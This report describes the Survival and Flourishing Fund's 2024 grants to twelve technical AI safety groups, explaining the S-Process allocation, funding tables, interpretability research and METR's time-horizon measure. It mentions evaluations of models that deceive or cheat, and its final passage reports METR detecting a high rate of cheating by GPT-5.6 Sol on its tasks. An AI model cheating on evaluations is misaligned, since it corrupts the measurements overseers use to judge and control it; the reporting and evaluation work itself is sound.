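# The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 grants to technical AI safety research groups

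## How the 2024 round divided the money, and what each technical group was recommended

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is a website that organises grant-making for donors concerned with the long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life. It collects applications, asks a changing group of independent assessors to evaluate them, and recommends an amount for each applicant, which the donors then pay. The main donor is Jaan Tallinn, a philanthropist who co-created Skype. Tallinn's donations also funded the grant of about $2 million with which SFF started in 2019.

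Much of this giving concerns the dangers of advanced AI. In its main 2024 round, SFF recommended $19.01 million in grants from Tallinn's money, to recipients including policy institutes, biosecurity projects, a journalism fellowship and training programmes for researchers. About $2.6 million, or 14% of the round, was for twelve groups that do technical AI safety research themselves. These groups run experiments on AI models, test what the models can do, or work on the mathematics of goals and reasoning.

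### From application to allotment

Applicants had until July 1, 2024 to file. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)'s *SFF-2024 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* (2024) introduced a new requirement that each applicant also request a speculation grant, a quick early grant that one person can approve without waiting for the round. Zvi Mowshowitz, one of the round's evaluators, writes in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (2024) that applicants needed at least $10,000 in such grants to enter the round. Evaluators could still consider an application without one, but this was rare. According to SFF's rules for 2026, over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had a speculation grant.

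The people who approve these grants, called speculators, have a reason to predict how the round's evaluators will value them. *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*, updated in February 2025, describes about 40 speculators with a combined budget of roughly $20 million. After each round, software calculates how much the evaluators valued every speculation grant, counting the most valuable dollar in the round as $1. Tallinn sets a total sum for refilling the speculators' budgets, and each speculator gets a share in proportion to the value of their grants. In SFF's worked example, a speculator with $200,000 grants $50,000 to an institute. The software calculates that grant's value as $33,000, and Tallinn's sum is three times the total value of all the grants, so the speculator gets back $99,000 and ends with $249,000.

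SFF subtracts any speculation grant a group has already received from the amount the round recommends, and recommends paying the remainder, or nothing if the grant was larger. SFF's table of results shows the speculation grant in parentheses. Timaeus, an interpretability group, is listed at $343,000 ($40,000), so it had already received $40,000 and was recommended a further $303,000. The Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory lab at the Australian National University (ANU) is listed at $32,000 ($480,000). The round recommended far less than a speculator had already given, so the lab kept the $480,000 and received nothing further.

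Twelve evaluators, whom SFF calls recommenders, then assessed the applications, with six on the Main track, three on the Freedom track and three on the Fairness track. SFF created the Freedom and Fairness tracks that year because it thought a consensus process neglected values that one political side champions more than the other. Applicants could flag themselves for either, but recommenders on every track could fund any eligible applicant. Half of the twelve let SFF publish their names: Scott Alexander, Benjamin Todd and Deger Turan (Main), Nell Watson and Mowshowitz (Freedom), and Irene Solaiman (Fairness).

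Each recommender stated how much an additional dollar to each applicant would be worth at every level of funding. Mowshowitz recalls that in 2021 recommenders could set only the value of the first dollar, the amount at which more money became useless, and the curve between those points. In 2024 they could build the curve from straight segments, so they could give a group's first $100,000 very high priority and anything beyond it almost none.

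The software then went round the recommenders in turn. At each turn, $1,000 from a recommender's share of the budget went to the applicant whose next dollar he or she valued most, given what each applicant had already received. This continued until every recommender's share ran out. Suppose a recommender has $60,000 and values the next dollar to group X at 1 − x/100,000, where x is the number of dollars X has already received, and the next dollar to group Y at a constant 0.6. If X starts with nothing and no one else funds it, the first forty turns go to X, by which point the value of its next dollar has fallen to 0.6, and the remaining twenty go to Y. If other recommenders have already given X $50,000, its next dollar is worth only 0.5, so all sixty turns go to Y. A recommender may therefore think well of a group and still give it nothing because others have already funded it.

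The round also included a simulated thirteenth recommender, the synthetic mean recommender, which averaged the twelve people's valuations with equal weight and allocated its own share of the budget. Tallinn decided how much money each recommender controlled and could adjust the amounts at the end. The published table does not separate those adjustments from the recommenders' allotments.

The round was larger than the $5 million to $15 million SFF had estimated. The *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $19.01 million in recommended grants, of which $3.99 million had already gone out as speculation grants, and an expected distribution of $19.86 million. The $0.85 million difference comes from speculation grants that exceeded the final recommendation, and the ANU lab accounts for $448,000 of it. The Main track supplied $11.78 million, Freedom $3.29 million, Fairness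 $2.26 million and the synthetic mean recommender $1.69 million. The round was still smaller than either of SFF's two 2023 rounds, which came to about $21 million each according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*.

### The amounts

A group counts as technical here if its main activity is research on AI models or on the mathematics of intelligent agents, and its own staff do that research. Of the twelve groups, Timaeus, Decode Research and Simplex work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model. Palisade Research, FAR.AI, Apollo Research and Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) mostly test what models can do or how they behave. The other five do theory: the Topos Institute, the Alignment Research Center, the mathematician Sam Eisenstat's research programme, the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group (ACS) and the Machine Intelligence Research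 Institute (MIRI).

The Center for AI Safety stands apart in the table because it combines research with advocacy and support for other researchers. Several other applicants sit near the line:

- MATS Research ($639,000) mainly trains researchers.
- Apart Research ($294,000) mixes its own studies with events for newcomers.
- The Basis Research Institute ($296,000) works on AI reasoning more broadly.
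- The ANU lab ($32,000) does philosophy.
- The BERI-DMIP Collaboration ($66,000) is a partnership through which the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative supports another group's work.

Adding all five would raise the technical share of the round from 14% to 21%, and adding the Center for AI Safety as well would raise it to 27%.

The 2024 amounts come from SFF's announcement, which takes precedence where other copies of the table differ. The 2025 amounts come from SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), and the 2026 amounts come from its running list of grants. All amounts are in thousands of dollars. "Mean" is the synthetic mean recommender, and "Spec." is the speculation grant, which the 2024 total already includes. Parentheses in the last two columns show the part that depends on matching donations.

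| Group | 2024 total | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Mean | Spec. | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Interpretability** | | | | | | | | |
| Timaeus | 343 | 343 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 276 (206) | 829 (316) |
| Decode Research | 133 | 86 | 0 | 0 | 47 | 20 | – | – |
| Simplex | 74 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 69 | 45 | – | 647 |
| **Evaluations** | | | | | | | | |
| Palisade Research | 586 | 586 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 230 | 1,133 (928) | 1,842 |
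| FAR.AI | 383 | 313 | 11 | 21 | 37 | 20 | 919 (719) | 875 (97) |
| Apollo Research | 251 | 224 | 0 | 0 | 26 | 10 | – | 315 |
| METR | 204 | 166 | 2 | 0 | 36 | 20 | 548 (428) | 2,201 (1,426) |
| **Theory** | | | | | | | | |
| Topos Institute | 213 | 0 | 213 | 0 | 0 | 120 | 220 (20) | 643 (418) |
| Alignment Research Center | 197 | 142 | 16 | 0 | 38 | 50 | – | – |
| Eisenstat | 103 | 0 | 103 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 593 | 500 |
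| ACS | 64 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 52 | 40 | 706 (306) | 1,580 (228) |
| MIRI | 54 | 0 | 54 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 1,607 (1,392) | – |
| **Twelve groups** | **2,605** | **1,865** | **411** | **21** | **305** | **655** | **6,002 (3,999)** | **9,432 (2,485)** |
| Center for AI Safety (mixed) | 1,146 | 1,050 | 19 | 0 | 77 | 50 | 289 | 492 (357) |

Some rows are off by about $1,000 because of rounding. A dash means SFF lists no recommendation for the group under its own name that year.

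The later columns aren't directly comparable with 2024 because in 2025 SFF introduced matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if other donors give too. Each applicant chose its own deadline and its own rate, from 25 cents to $4 of Tallinn's money per outside dollar. FAR.AI chose 25 cents, so it had to raise about $2.9 million elsewhere to claim its full $719,000. Timaeus chose 75 cents and needed about $275,000 to claim $206,000. Accepting a pledge also raised an applicant's valuation in the software, so the larger totals partly reflect the new rule. Two-thirds of the $6.0 million recommended for the twelve groups in 2025 depended on matching.

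SFF's pages give different amounts for two of these pledges. The running list marks all of MIRI's $1,607,000 and $1,123,000 of Palisade's money as conditional. The pledges in the 2025 announcement are smaller, and each equals the group's recommendation minus its speculation grant.

The $63.64 million 2026 round had a second funder, Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of the foundation Good Ventures. He supplied about $4.3 million of the $9.4 million that SFF recommended for nine of the twelve groups. The conditional part for 2026 consists of the amounts that SFF marks with the sign it used for matching pledges in 2025. Across the three years, the twelve groups' share of the main round stayed between 14% and 17%, so most of the increase in their funding came from the growth of the rounds.

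### Which track paid for which research

The Main track supplied $1,289,000 of the $1,424,000 for evaluation groups and $434,000 of the $550,000 for interpretability groups, and the synthetic mean recommender covered nearly all of the rest. The Freedom track supplied about $398,000 of the $631,000 for theory groups, including all of the money for Topos, Eisenstat and MIRI. The Main track contributed only $142,000 to theory, all of it for the Alignment Research Center.

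The people on the Freedom track explain this better than its published brief, which asked for work on free speech, individual liberties and the sovereignty of self-governing territories. Mowshowitz, one of the three people on the track, writes that each recommender's top priorities always get funded, so an applicant mostly needs "a champion or champions" who value it highly. SFF likewise says that the process favours what at least one recommender is excited to fund, and that the results do not represent the group's average opinion. At the first session, Mowshowitz asked how much weight freedom should carry and was told it should carry some, but not to the exclusion of other factors. Few applicants had a strong freedom case, so he considered all the applications. He rated training programmes lower because he expected others to favour them, and kept agent foundations (mathematical research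 on goals, concepts and reasoning) under consideration even though any benefit from it was a long way off.

This fits the pattern but does not prove which recommender directed the money, because SFF publishes totals by track, not by person. The other two Freedom recommenders may have shared Mowshowitz's preferences or held them more strongly.

The synthetic mean column, which averages all twelve valuations, helps distinguish broad, mild support from strong individual backing. Simplex got $69,000 of its $74,000 from this average and ACS got $52,000 of its $64,000, which suggests that several people mildly approved of each group but no strong backer had money to spend on it. Palisade and Timaeus have zeros in this column, probably because the Main track had already given them so much that their next dollar ranked low on the averaged scale.

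The amounts also reflect hurried judgments. Mowshowitz had well over 100 applications to judge and three or four three-hour meetings to discuss them, and about $1 million depended on his decisions. He read most applications once and spent perhaps 30 to 60 minutes on the phone for each one he looked into further. He compares the process to blitz chess. He was most confident when he had a single signal that was hard to fake, such as excellent work he could check himself or a person he trusted vouching for the project. He concedes that this favours insiders and that he probably did not correct for it enough.

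The amount a group requested also affected its recommendation. After he wrote about the 2021 round that the process rewards asking for a lot, he met many applicants asking for far more than they had ever spent, and he marked down those whose requests he thought excessive. A small recommendation in the 2024 table is weak evidence about the quality of the research, because the group may have asked for little, its case may have needed more time to check than anyone had, or recommenders may have expected others to pay.

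### Who else would pay

Benjamin Todd describes the wider funding situation in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, written after he served on the Main track. Good Ventures supplied more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety, but it had stopped funding several kinds of organisation, including MIRI. It was also passing over others it judged to be below its bar, including most agent foundations work. Todd guesses that such groups could reach only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money. Because so many applicants without access to Good Ventures were competing for Tallinn's money, he estimates that these groups had to look 1.5 to 3 times as valuable per dollar as other applicants to win the same grant in the SFF round.

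The multiple is one recommender's estimate, and Todd does not show how he reached it. The direction is plausible, and it applies more to theory than to the other two fields. Good Ventures did fund technical non-profits such as FAR.AI, though Todd thinks it probably didn't give them enough.

SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024) shows how the same valuations would have divided a larger budget. Palisade would have received another $250,000 if the budget had grown by $5 million, or $410,000 if it had grown by $10 million. The corresponding increases were $110,000 or $260,000 for FAR.AI; $90,000 or $130,000 for Decode Research; $70,000 or $130,000 for Eisenstat; and $320,000 or $640,000 for the Center for AI Safety. The extra $10 million would also have brought $220,000 to Timaeus, $120,000 to METR, $110,000 each to Apollo and the Alignment Research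 Center, and $70,000 to Topos.

The list omits additions that were both under $100,000 and under a tenth of the applicant's request. Simplex, ACS and MIRI do not appear on it. The technical groups would have received about 16% of the extra $10 million, close to their share of the actual round, so more money would have increased their grants without much changing the share that went to technical work. Todd warns that recommenders had thought less about these additions, so the individual figures deserve little weight.

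### Tallinn's other grants in 2024

Tallinn also funded grants outside the S-Process in 2024, through SFF's Initiative Committee, which began that year and takes no applications. Tallinn and the SFF advisers Andrew Critch and Eric Rogstad discuss ideas with two to five anonymous voters, who approve or reject each grant. The committee's page at SFF lists 28 grants for 2024, totaling about $16.6 million.

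The committee gave $4 million to Mila, the AI research institute in Quebec, for a programme called Safe AI for Humanity. That grant is larger than the main round's combined recommendations for the twelve technical groups. The committee also gave the Center for AI Safety $1.3 million in two grants, more than the main round did, and gave Topos $400,000, nearly twice its S-Process recommendation. Mowshowitz received an unconditional gift of $200,000, which is relevant to judging his account of a process that Tallinn funds.

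The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists $4.1 million from a separate round for hardware that would let parties to an agreement on AI verify how others use their chips. Tallinn provided $2.7 million of it, the Future of Life Institute $1 million and Blake Borgeson $0.4 million. None of the twelve groups took part, although the Center for AI Safety and Mila each had a recommendation of under $30,000. Tallinn's funding for 2024 totals about $39 million across the three channels, and the main round's recommendations for the twelve groups are less than 7% of that.

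### How far a grant can explain later work

SFF recommended money to all twelve groups as general support, which a group may spend on any of its work. Such a grant pays for part of the group's salaries, computing and rent, so no particular paper can be attributed to it. The grant's effect is the difference between what the group did and what it would have done without the money, which depends on how other funders would have responded.

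The grants may have made little difference to the larger groups. Todd put Apollo's budget in the millions, compared with $251,000 from SFF, and Mowshowitz observed that METR's budget was quickly outgrowing SFF's. The grants more likely had an effect where Good Ventures and most other donors would not fund the work, as with much of the theory research, but even those groups could have found another donor or continued with less money.

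SFF's 2023 grants may have contributed as much as the 2024 round to results these groups published in early 2025. In the second half of 2023, SFF recommended $643,000 for Apollo, $455,000 for Timaeus and $370,000 for Palisade, and over the whole year it recommended about $3.6 million for FAR.AI. SFF expected to pay the 2024 grants within three weeks to three months of announcing its results, so research finished before the announcement could have drawn on the speculation grant at most.

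The published amounts are recommendations and may differ from what the groups received. SFF warned that some grants might not happen if Tallinn found them too difficult or slow to arrange. Speculation grants made up $655,000 of the twelve groups' total, and the other $1.95 million was still to be paid when SFF announced the results.

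## Interpretability: Timaeus, Decode Research and Simplex

A language model consists of millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Engineers choose the training procedure but not what the model learns, and interpretability researchers try to work out what it has learned. Timaeus studies how small changes to a model's parameters affect its errors. Decode Research runs a public website for examining what other researchers find inside models. Simplex uses mathematics to predict what a model's internal state should look like, then checks the prediction.

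It is unsettled how much this kind of research helps with safety. Barez, Wu and colleagues write in their 2026 survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that it is unclear whether current methods can deal with the failures that behavioural tests miss.

In *The Big Nonprofits Post*, Mowshowitz says he put a lower priority on direct research support because his funds were limited and other donors could easily see the value of such work. This may explain why the Freedom track gave these groups nothing.

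### Timaeus and singular learning theory

Timaeus began in October 2023 with four people and $145,000. It applies singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, to neural networks.

The theory starts from the loss, a number that measures how badly a model predicts its data. Classical statistics often assumes that there is one best setting of the parameters and that any small change to it increases the loss. This assumption fails for neural networks because many nearby settings compute the same function. Statisticians call such models singular.

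Singular learning theory measures how much a model's parameters can vary while still fitting the data. Near a trained model, the volume of parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε approaches zero, ignoring a logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient.

Suppose the data determine all d parameters, so that changing them by u₁, …, u_d raises the loss by u₁² + … + u_d². The loss then stays within ε of its minimum only inside a ball of radius √ε. The volume of a d-dimensional ball is proportional to the d-th power of its radius, here (√ε)^d = ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2. With two parameters, λ is 1, and dividing ε by 100 divides the area by 100.

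A free direction, along which the loss doesn't change, lowers λ. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives the example of two parameters whose loss rises as (u + v)². Raising u and lowering v by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so the settings with loss below ε form a strip along that direction. The strip's length is fixed and its width is proportional to √ε, which makes λ = 1/2. A hundredfold cut in ε therefore shrinks the area only tenfold. A direction along which the loss rises as u⁴ is an intermediate case and contributes 1/4 to λ.

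The coefficient λ affects which solution a learner settles on. In Bayesian learning from n data points, the weight on a solution with loss L is roughly proportional to e^(−nL) × n^(−λ). If two solutions have equal loss, the one with the smaller λ gets more weight, so λ determines which algorithm the learner favours (*Patterning*, 2026).

In its review of 2024, Timaeus describes an experiment that fits this account. Researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to solve regression problems from examples. With an intermediate number of training tasks, the networks first learned a general method, then switched to one that memorised the particular tasks. The memorising method had a lower loss but a higher λ, and with enough tasks it became too complex for the networks to learn. Ordinary training isn't Bayesian learning, so researchers need experiments like this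 to show that the theory applies to it.

Researchers can't measure the volume directly in a large model, so they estimate λ by sampling. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, draw parameter settings w near the trained setting w\* with probability proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)|w − w\*|²).

The first term favours settings with low loss, and the second keeps them close to w\*. The researcher chooses β and γ. The estimate of λ is nβ times the average increase in loss across the draws. Each direction in which the loss rises steeply contributes 1/(2nβ) to that average and so adds 1/2 to the estimate, as in the volume calculation.

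Much of this groundwork predates the grant. By the end of 2024, Timaeus and its collaborators had checked the estimator against cases with known answers and shown that small transformers learn in stages, some of which are visible in λ but not in the loss. They had also tracked how individual parts of a network specialised and run the estimator on models with billions of parameters.

### What the susceptibility papers found

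Since the grant, Timaeus has worked mainly on susceptibilities, which measure how one component of a model responds to a small change in the data. The components are usually attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one position in the text to another. Timaeus was already developing susceptibilities when it wrote its review of 2024.

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, define the quantity by imagining slightly more weight on one token (a word or piece of a word) in a given context. They sample small changes to a head's parameters and record how the model's overall loss moves together with its loss on that token. The susceptibility is minus the covariance of the head's effect on overall loss with the token's loss relative to the average:

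χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L).

Here ℓ is the loss on the token, L is the overall loss, and φ is the rise in L when only that head's parameters change. If the changes that raise L also make the token less likely, χ is negative and the head probably helps to predict the token. A positive χ suggests that the head hinders that prediction.

The 2025 experiments used a transformer with only 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads in two layers. Baker and colleagues computed susceptibilities for 20,000 tokens from each of several collections of text and looked for the main patterns of variation. The largest pattern, which accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second, mostly separated the beginnings of words from their endings. The next largest pattern separated out the induction circuit, a group of five heads that continue repeated phrases, so that after "the cat … the"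 the model predicts "cat". The same circuit appeared in all four copies of the model they trained from different random starts.

This shows that the method can recover a circuit that researchers had already found by switching heads off, but the pattern accounted for less than 2% of the variation in either layer. Another pattern matched the heads that handle closing brackets, though less clearly.

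In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) found signs of a mechanism for counting spaces and line breaks that earlier studies of the same model had missed. They mapped tokens in two dimensions at four points in training, placing tokens with similar susceptibilities close together. Early on, different kinds of token were mixed together. By the end they had separated into bands, and a cluster that the researchers call the "spacing fin", which they link to the counting mechanism, had broken away from the main body. Maps of this kind can distort distances, so the researchers relied on large-scale features and checked them against average susceptibilities for each kind of token.

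In January 2026, researchers applied the method to Pythia-14M, a public language model with 14 million parameters. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) analysed 780,000 tokens in context and found 510 clusters that people could interpret. For example, full stops inside numbers fall in a different cluster from those that end sentences. The clusters stayed coherent in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Half of them matched features that a rival method, the sparse autoencoder, had found in a somewhat larger Pythia model, which is good evidence that those clusters reflect real structure in the model. The rest could reflect structure that sparse autoencoders miss, or they could have little bearing on how the model works.

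### Does the theory add anything beyond curvature?

In November 2026, Ji and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, carried out the most demanding test of the theory from outside Timaeus. They tested Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on closing nested brackets correctly at 154 points in its training. They first intervened on the network, without using the theory, to identify 26 components that do this task. Then they measured how the loss changes around each of the model's 144 components.

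At the end of training, estimates of λ ranked the components in much the same order as the effects of switching them off, with a rank correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, where the researchers had not identified the circuit, the correlation fell to 0.16. Across training, changes in a component's curvature, meaning how steeply the loss rises around its trained parameters, had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in its importance. Most of this correlation reflected a trend across the whole model, since comparing a component's curvature with the importance of a typical component gave 0.50.

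Curvature is a much older and simpler idea than singular learning theory, so the theory's added complexity is justified only if λ measures something more than curvature. In this test, curvature typically accounted for all but 0.032% of the estimate of λ, as long as the sampled changes were small enough to preserve the model's predictions. The estimate also kept rising as the researchers made the sampling stricter, because the curvatures range continuously from steep to nearly flat, with no natural point at which to stop counting directions.

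The result also casts doubt on earlier estimates. Ji and colleagues found that the standard sampling method moves each parameter by several times its typical size, enough to change the model's predictions. Baker and colleagues had already said that sampling quality was the main limitation of their method.

This evidence is not enough to dismiss the theory. Ji and colleagues found that terms beyond curvature do help to predict what happens when two components are switched off together, though only weakly, with correlations of about 0.15 for pairs in the bracket circuit and 0.05 for other pairs. They also tested λ more thoroughly than they tested susceptibilities. In *Interpretability for Turing Machines*, Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues (2026) constructed a small example in which susceptibilities detect structure that curvature cannot.

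The rest of that paper concerns simple idealised computers whose workings are fully known. Some of these machines use separate internal states for accepted and rejected inputs. Snikkers and colleagues proved that this separation produces a simple pattern in the susceptibilities, and their estimates for a large set of small machines agreed with the proof. The theory can therefore reveal more than curvature in principle, but the evidence from Pythia-1B suggests that λ reveals little beyond curvature in a real language model.

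Timaeus also missed its target of scaling to models with tens of billions of parameters during 2025. The largest models in Ji and colleagues' list of applications are a language model with 6.9 billion parameters and a reward model, used to score other models' answers, with 9 billion.

### Timaeus's budget and the move to Resolution

Timaeus said its funding for 2025 was about $2.5 million and that it expected its team of eight to grow to as many as 12. The $343,000 from SFF's 2024 round equals about 14% of that funding, or the average cost of one or two staff members.

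Baker and colleagues thank SFF, Open Philanthropy and a regranting programme at Manifund for their support. SFF had also backed Timaeus in 2023, so it's unclear from the acknowledgement which grant helped. Snikkers and colleagues did most of their work while three of them were at Timaeus, but they say the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency funded the project.

Mowshowitz thought Timaeus had done solid work and called it close to a "slam dunk" for donors who want to fund interpretability, though he said he is not especially good at judging papers.

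The people who led Timaeus have since moved to a much larger organisation. In June, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that researchers from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute had launched a non-profit called Sequent. Two weeks after the launch, Geoffrey Irving, previously the institute's chief scientist, announced that the non-profit would be renamed Resolution because a software verification startup was already called Sequent. Resolution lists four people from Timaeus on its founding team: Jesse Hoogland, Daniel Murfet, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi. Singular learning theory is now one of several approaches in its portfolio.

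Resolution aims to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. According to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of the grant is firm and $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient Giving had already supported Timaeus under its former name, Open Philanthropy. The firm $108 million is more than 300 times what SFF recommended for Timaeus in 2024.

### Decode Research and sparse autoencoders

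The fund recommended $133,000 for Decode Research, which mainly builds tools. Its best-known product is Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can examine the inside of a language model without writing code. Much of what it displays comes from sparse autoencoders, the method Gordon and colleagues used for comparison.

As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Each number usually responds to several unrelated things, so examining the numbers one at a time explains little. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the list in terms of a much larger set of features. It is trained to reconstruct the original activations accurately while keeping only a few features active at once. If this works, each feature stands for something recognisable, such as legal language or a closing bracket.

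A Neuronpedia page for a feature shows the passages that activate it most strongly and a description, usually written by another AI model. Visitors can try their own text, or strengthen the feature and see how the model's answers change. In 2024, before SFF made its recommendations, Google DeepMind used the site to publish Gemma Scope, a large collection of sparse autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models. In 2025, Anthropic worked with Decode Research to release tools that trace how features influence one another as a model produces an answer, and Neuronpedia hosts the interface.

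Decode Research staff also helped write *SAEBench* (2025), by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, which compared more than 200 sparse autoencoders on eight measures. Researchers had usually judged an autoencoder by how accurately it reconstructs activations with a given number of active features. The comparison showed that autoencoders with better scores on such measures are not reliably more useful. One design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, scored slightly worse on the usual measures but was much better at separating concepts.

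Researchers have also questioned whether sparse autoencoders are worth using. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested them as a way to detect concepts in a model's activations when data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled. Adding them to simpler methods brought no consistent improvement. In *AxBench* (2025), Wu, Arora and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders performed worse than simple baselines at steering a model's behaviour, and that prompting worked best. The survey by Barez and colleagues lists further problems, including features that never activate, duplicate features, and features that change when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start.

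These results are strong evidence against using sparse autoencoders to detect or control a concept that researchers can already specify. They are weaker evidence against using the autoencoders for exploration, because the simple detectors need labelled examples of a concept, whereas a sparse autoencoder can find concepts that nobody thought to look for. Neuronpedia is mostly a tool for exploration, and it also displays results from other methods, so it could stay useful even if researchers abandon sparse autoencoders.

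### Simplex and belief states

Simplex, led by Paul Riechers and Adam Shai, starts from the claim that a transformer trained only to predict the next token comes to represent what its researchers call a belief state in its activations. If a process with hidden states generates a text, the belief state is the set of probabilities of those hidden states, given the text so far. Tracking these probabilities is the best way to predict what comes next.

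For example, a source might always be in one of two hidden states, A or B. In state A it prints 0 three-quarters of the time and 1 otherwise, and in state B the probabilities are reversed. After each digit it switches state with probability 0.1. A reader who knows these rules but not the starting state initially gives A a 50% probability.

1. The source prints 0. This is three times as likely under A, so the probability of A rises to 75%. Allowing for a possible switch brings it to 70%.
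2. The source prints 0 again. The probability rises to 87.5%, or 80% after allowing for a switch.
3. The source prints 1. The probability falls to about 57%, or 56% after allowing for a switch.

With two hidden states, the belief is a single number, or a point on a line. With three, it is a point in a triangle, and for some processes the points a reader can reach form a fractal. This makes the prediction a strong test, because a fractal is unlikely to appear in a network's activations by chance.

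Shai, Marzen and colleagues tested the prediction in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024). They trained a small transformer on text from a process with three hidden states and found that a linear map from its activations to the correct beliefs reproduced the fractal.

In the two-state example, the probabilities of the next token carry the same information as the belief, so the example can't show whether the network represents more than those probabilities. The researchers therefore also used a process that outputs two random bits and then a third bit determined by them. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but a good predictor has to remember it to predict the third. The network kept this kind of information, spread over several layers.

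The paper appeared in May 2024, before the application deadline for the SFF round, so the $74,000 that SFF recommended cannot have paid for it. Later work studied how the network computes its beliefs. A reader updates a belief one token at a time, while a transformer's attention heads process many positions at once. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) found that a single layer computes an approximate version of the update in parallel and that later layers refine it. *Neural Networks Leverage Nominally Quantum and Post-Quantum Representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) extended the finding to processes that no finite set of ordinary hidden states can describe. The networks learned compact representations of these as well.

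All three papers use artificial data from processes the researchers chose, which let them calculate the correct beliefs and compare them with the activations. Nobody knows the hidden states behind ordinary text, so the same test does not apply directly to a commercial language model.

Mowshowitz rated Simplex below Timaeus but saw reliable signs that it would do good interpretability work, and said he would be comfortable backing it. In 2026, Resolution's founders named Simplex among the theory groups that were expanding.

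## Evaluations: METR, Apollo Research, Palisade Research, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety

In an evaluation, researchers give a model tasks or put it in a situation and record what it does. METR mainly measures how much work a model can do on its own. Apollo Research, Palisade Research and FAR.AI test whether models deceive, cheat or go along with harmful requests. The Center for AI Safety's best-known test is an exam in expert knowledge. Researchers can run these tests without understanding a model's parameters, but the results depend on the tasks they choose, and the model may behave differently outside the test.

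### METR and the length of task a model can finish

METR's main measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. A Google DeepMind engineer quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph* described it as many people's introduction to the case that AI will matter a great deal.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) reports tests of AI models on 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out a script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. One of the longer ones, making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, takes about eight hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and the researchers measured the length of each of these by the geometric mean time of the successful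 attempts. Each model tried every task about eight times.

The researchers fit a curve to each model's results. If t is the human time for a task and h is the model's time horizon, the estimated odds of success are

(h/t)^β,

where β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of 30-minute tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its odds are 4 to 1, then even, then 1 to 4, so each fourfold increase in length cuts the odds to a quarter. A curve with h = 2 hours and β = 1 matches all three results, and the model's time horizon is two hours. Its 80% horizon, the length at which it succeeds four times out of five, is only 30 minutes. Among the models in the study, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

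A two-hour horizon means that a model succeeds, on average, about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. The model usually finishes several times faster than a person would, and its chance of success varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, who may be much slower than those who know it well. When Kwa and colleagues tested this on some of METR's own programming work, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code.

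GPT-2, released in 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3 reached 110 minutes in 2025. Over that period the horizon doubled about every seven months. Kwa and colleagues estimated the doubling time at 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days, and noted that growth might have sped up since 2024. In January 2026 METR introduced a larger set of tasks, and the long-run estimate remained about seven months.

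The larger task set soon became too easy. On January 14, 2026, Cotra forecast that the best model would reach a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). She has since joined METR, which in February estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR had only about 230 tasks, none of them longer than 30 hours. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, few failures remain for estimating where its success rate drops to half. David Rein of METR warned publicly that the estimate was very noisy (Understanding AI). By February METR was describing the set as nearly saturated, and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

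Cheating made the estimates even harder to interpret. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had run with the same software. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted cheating attempts.

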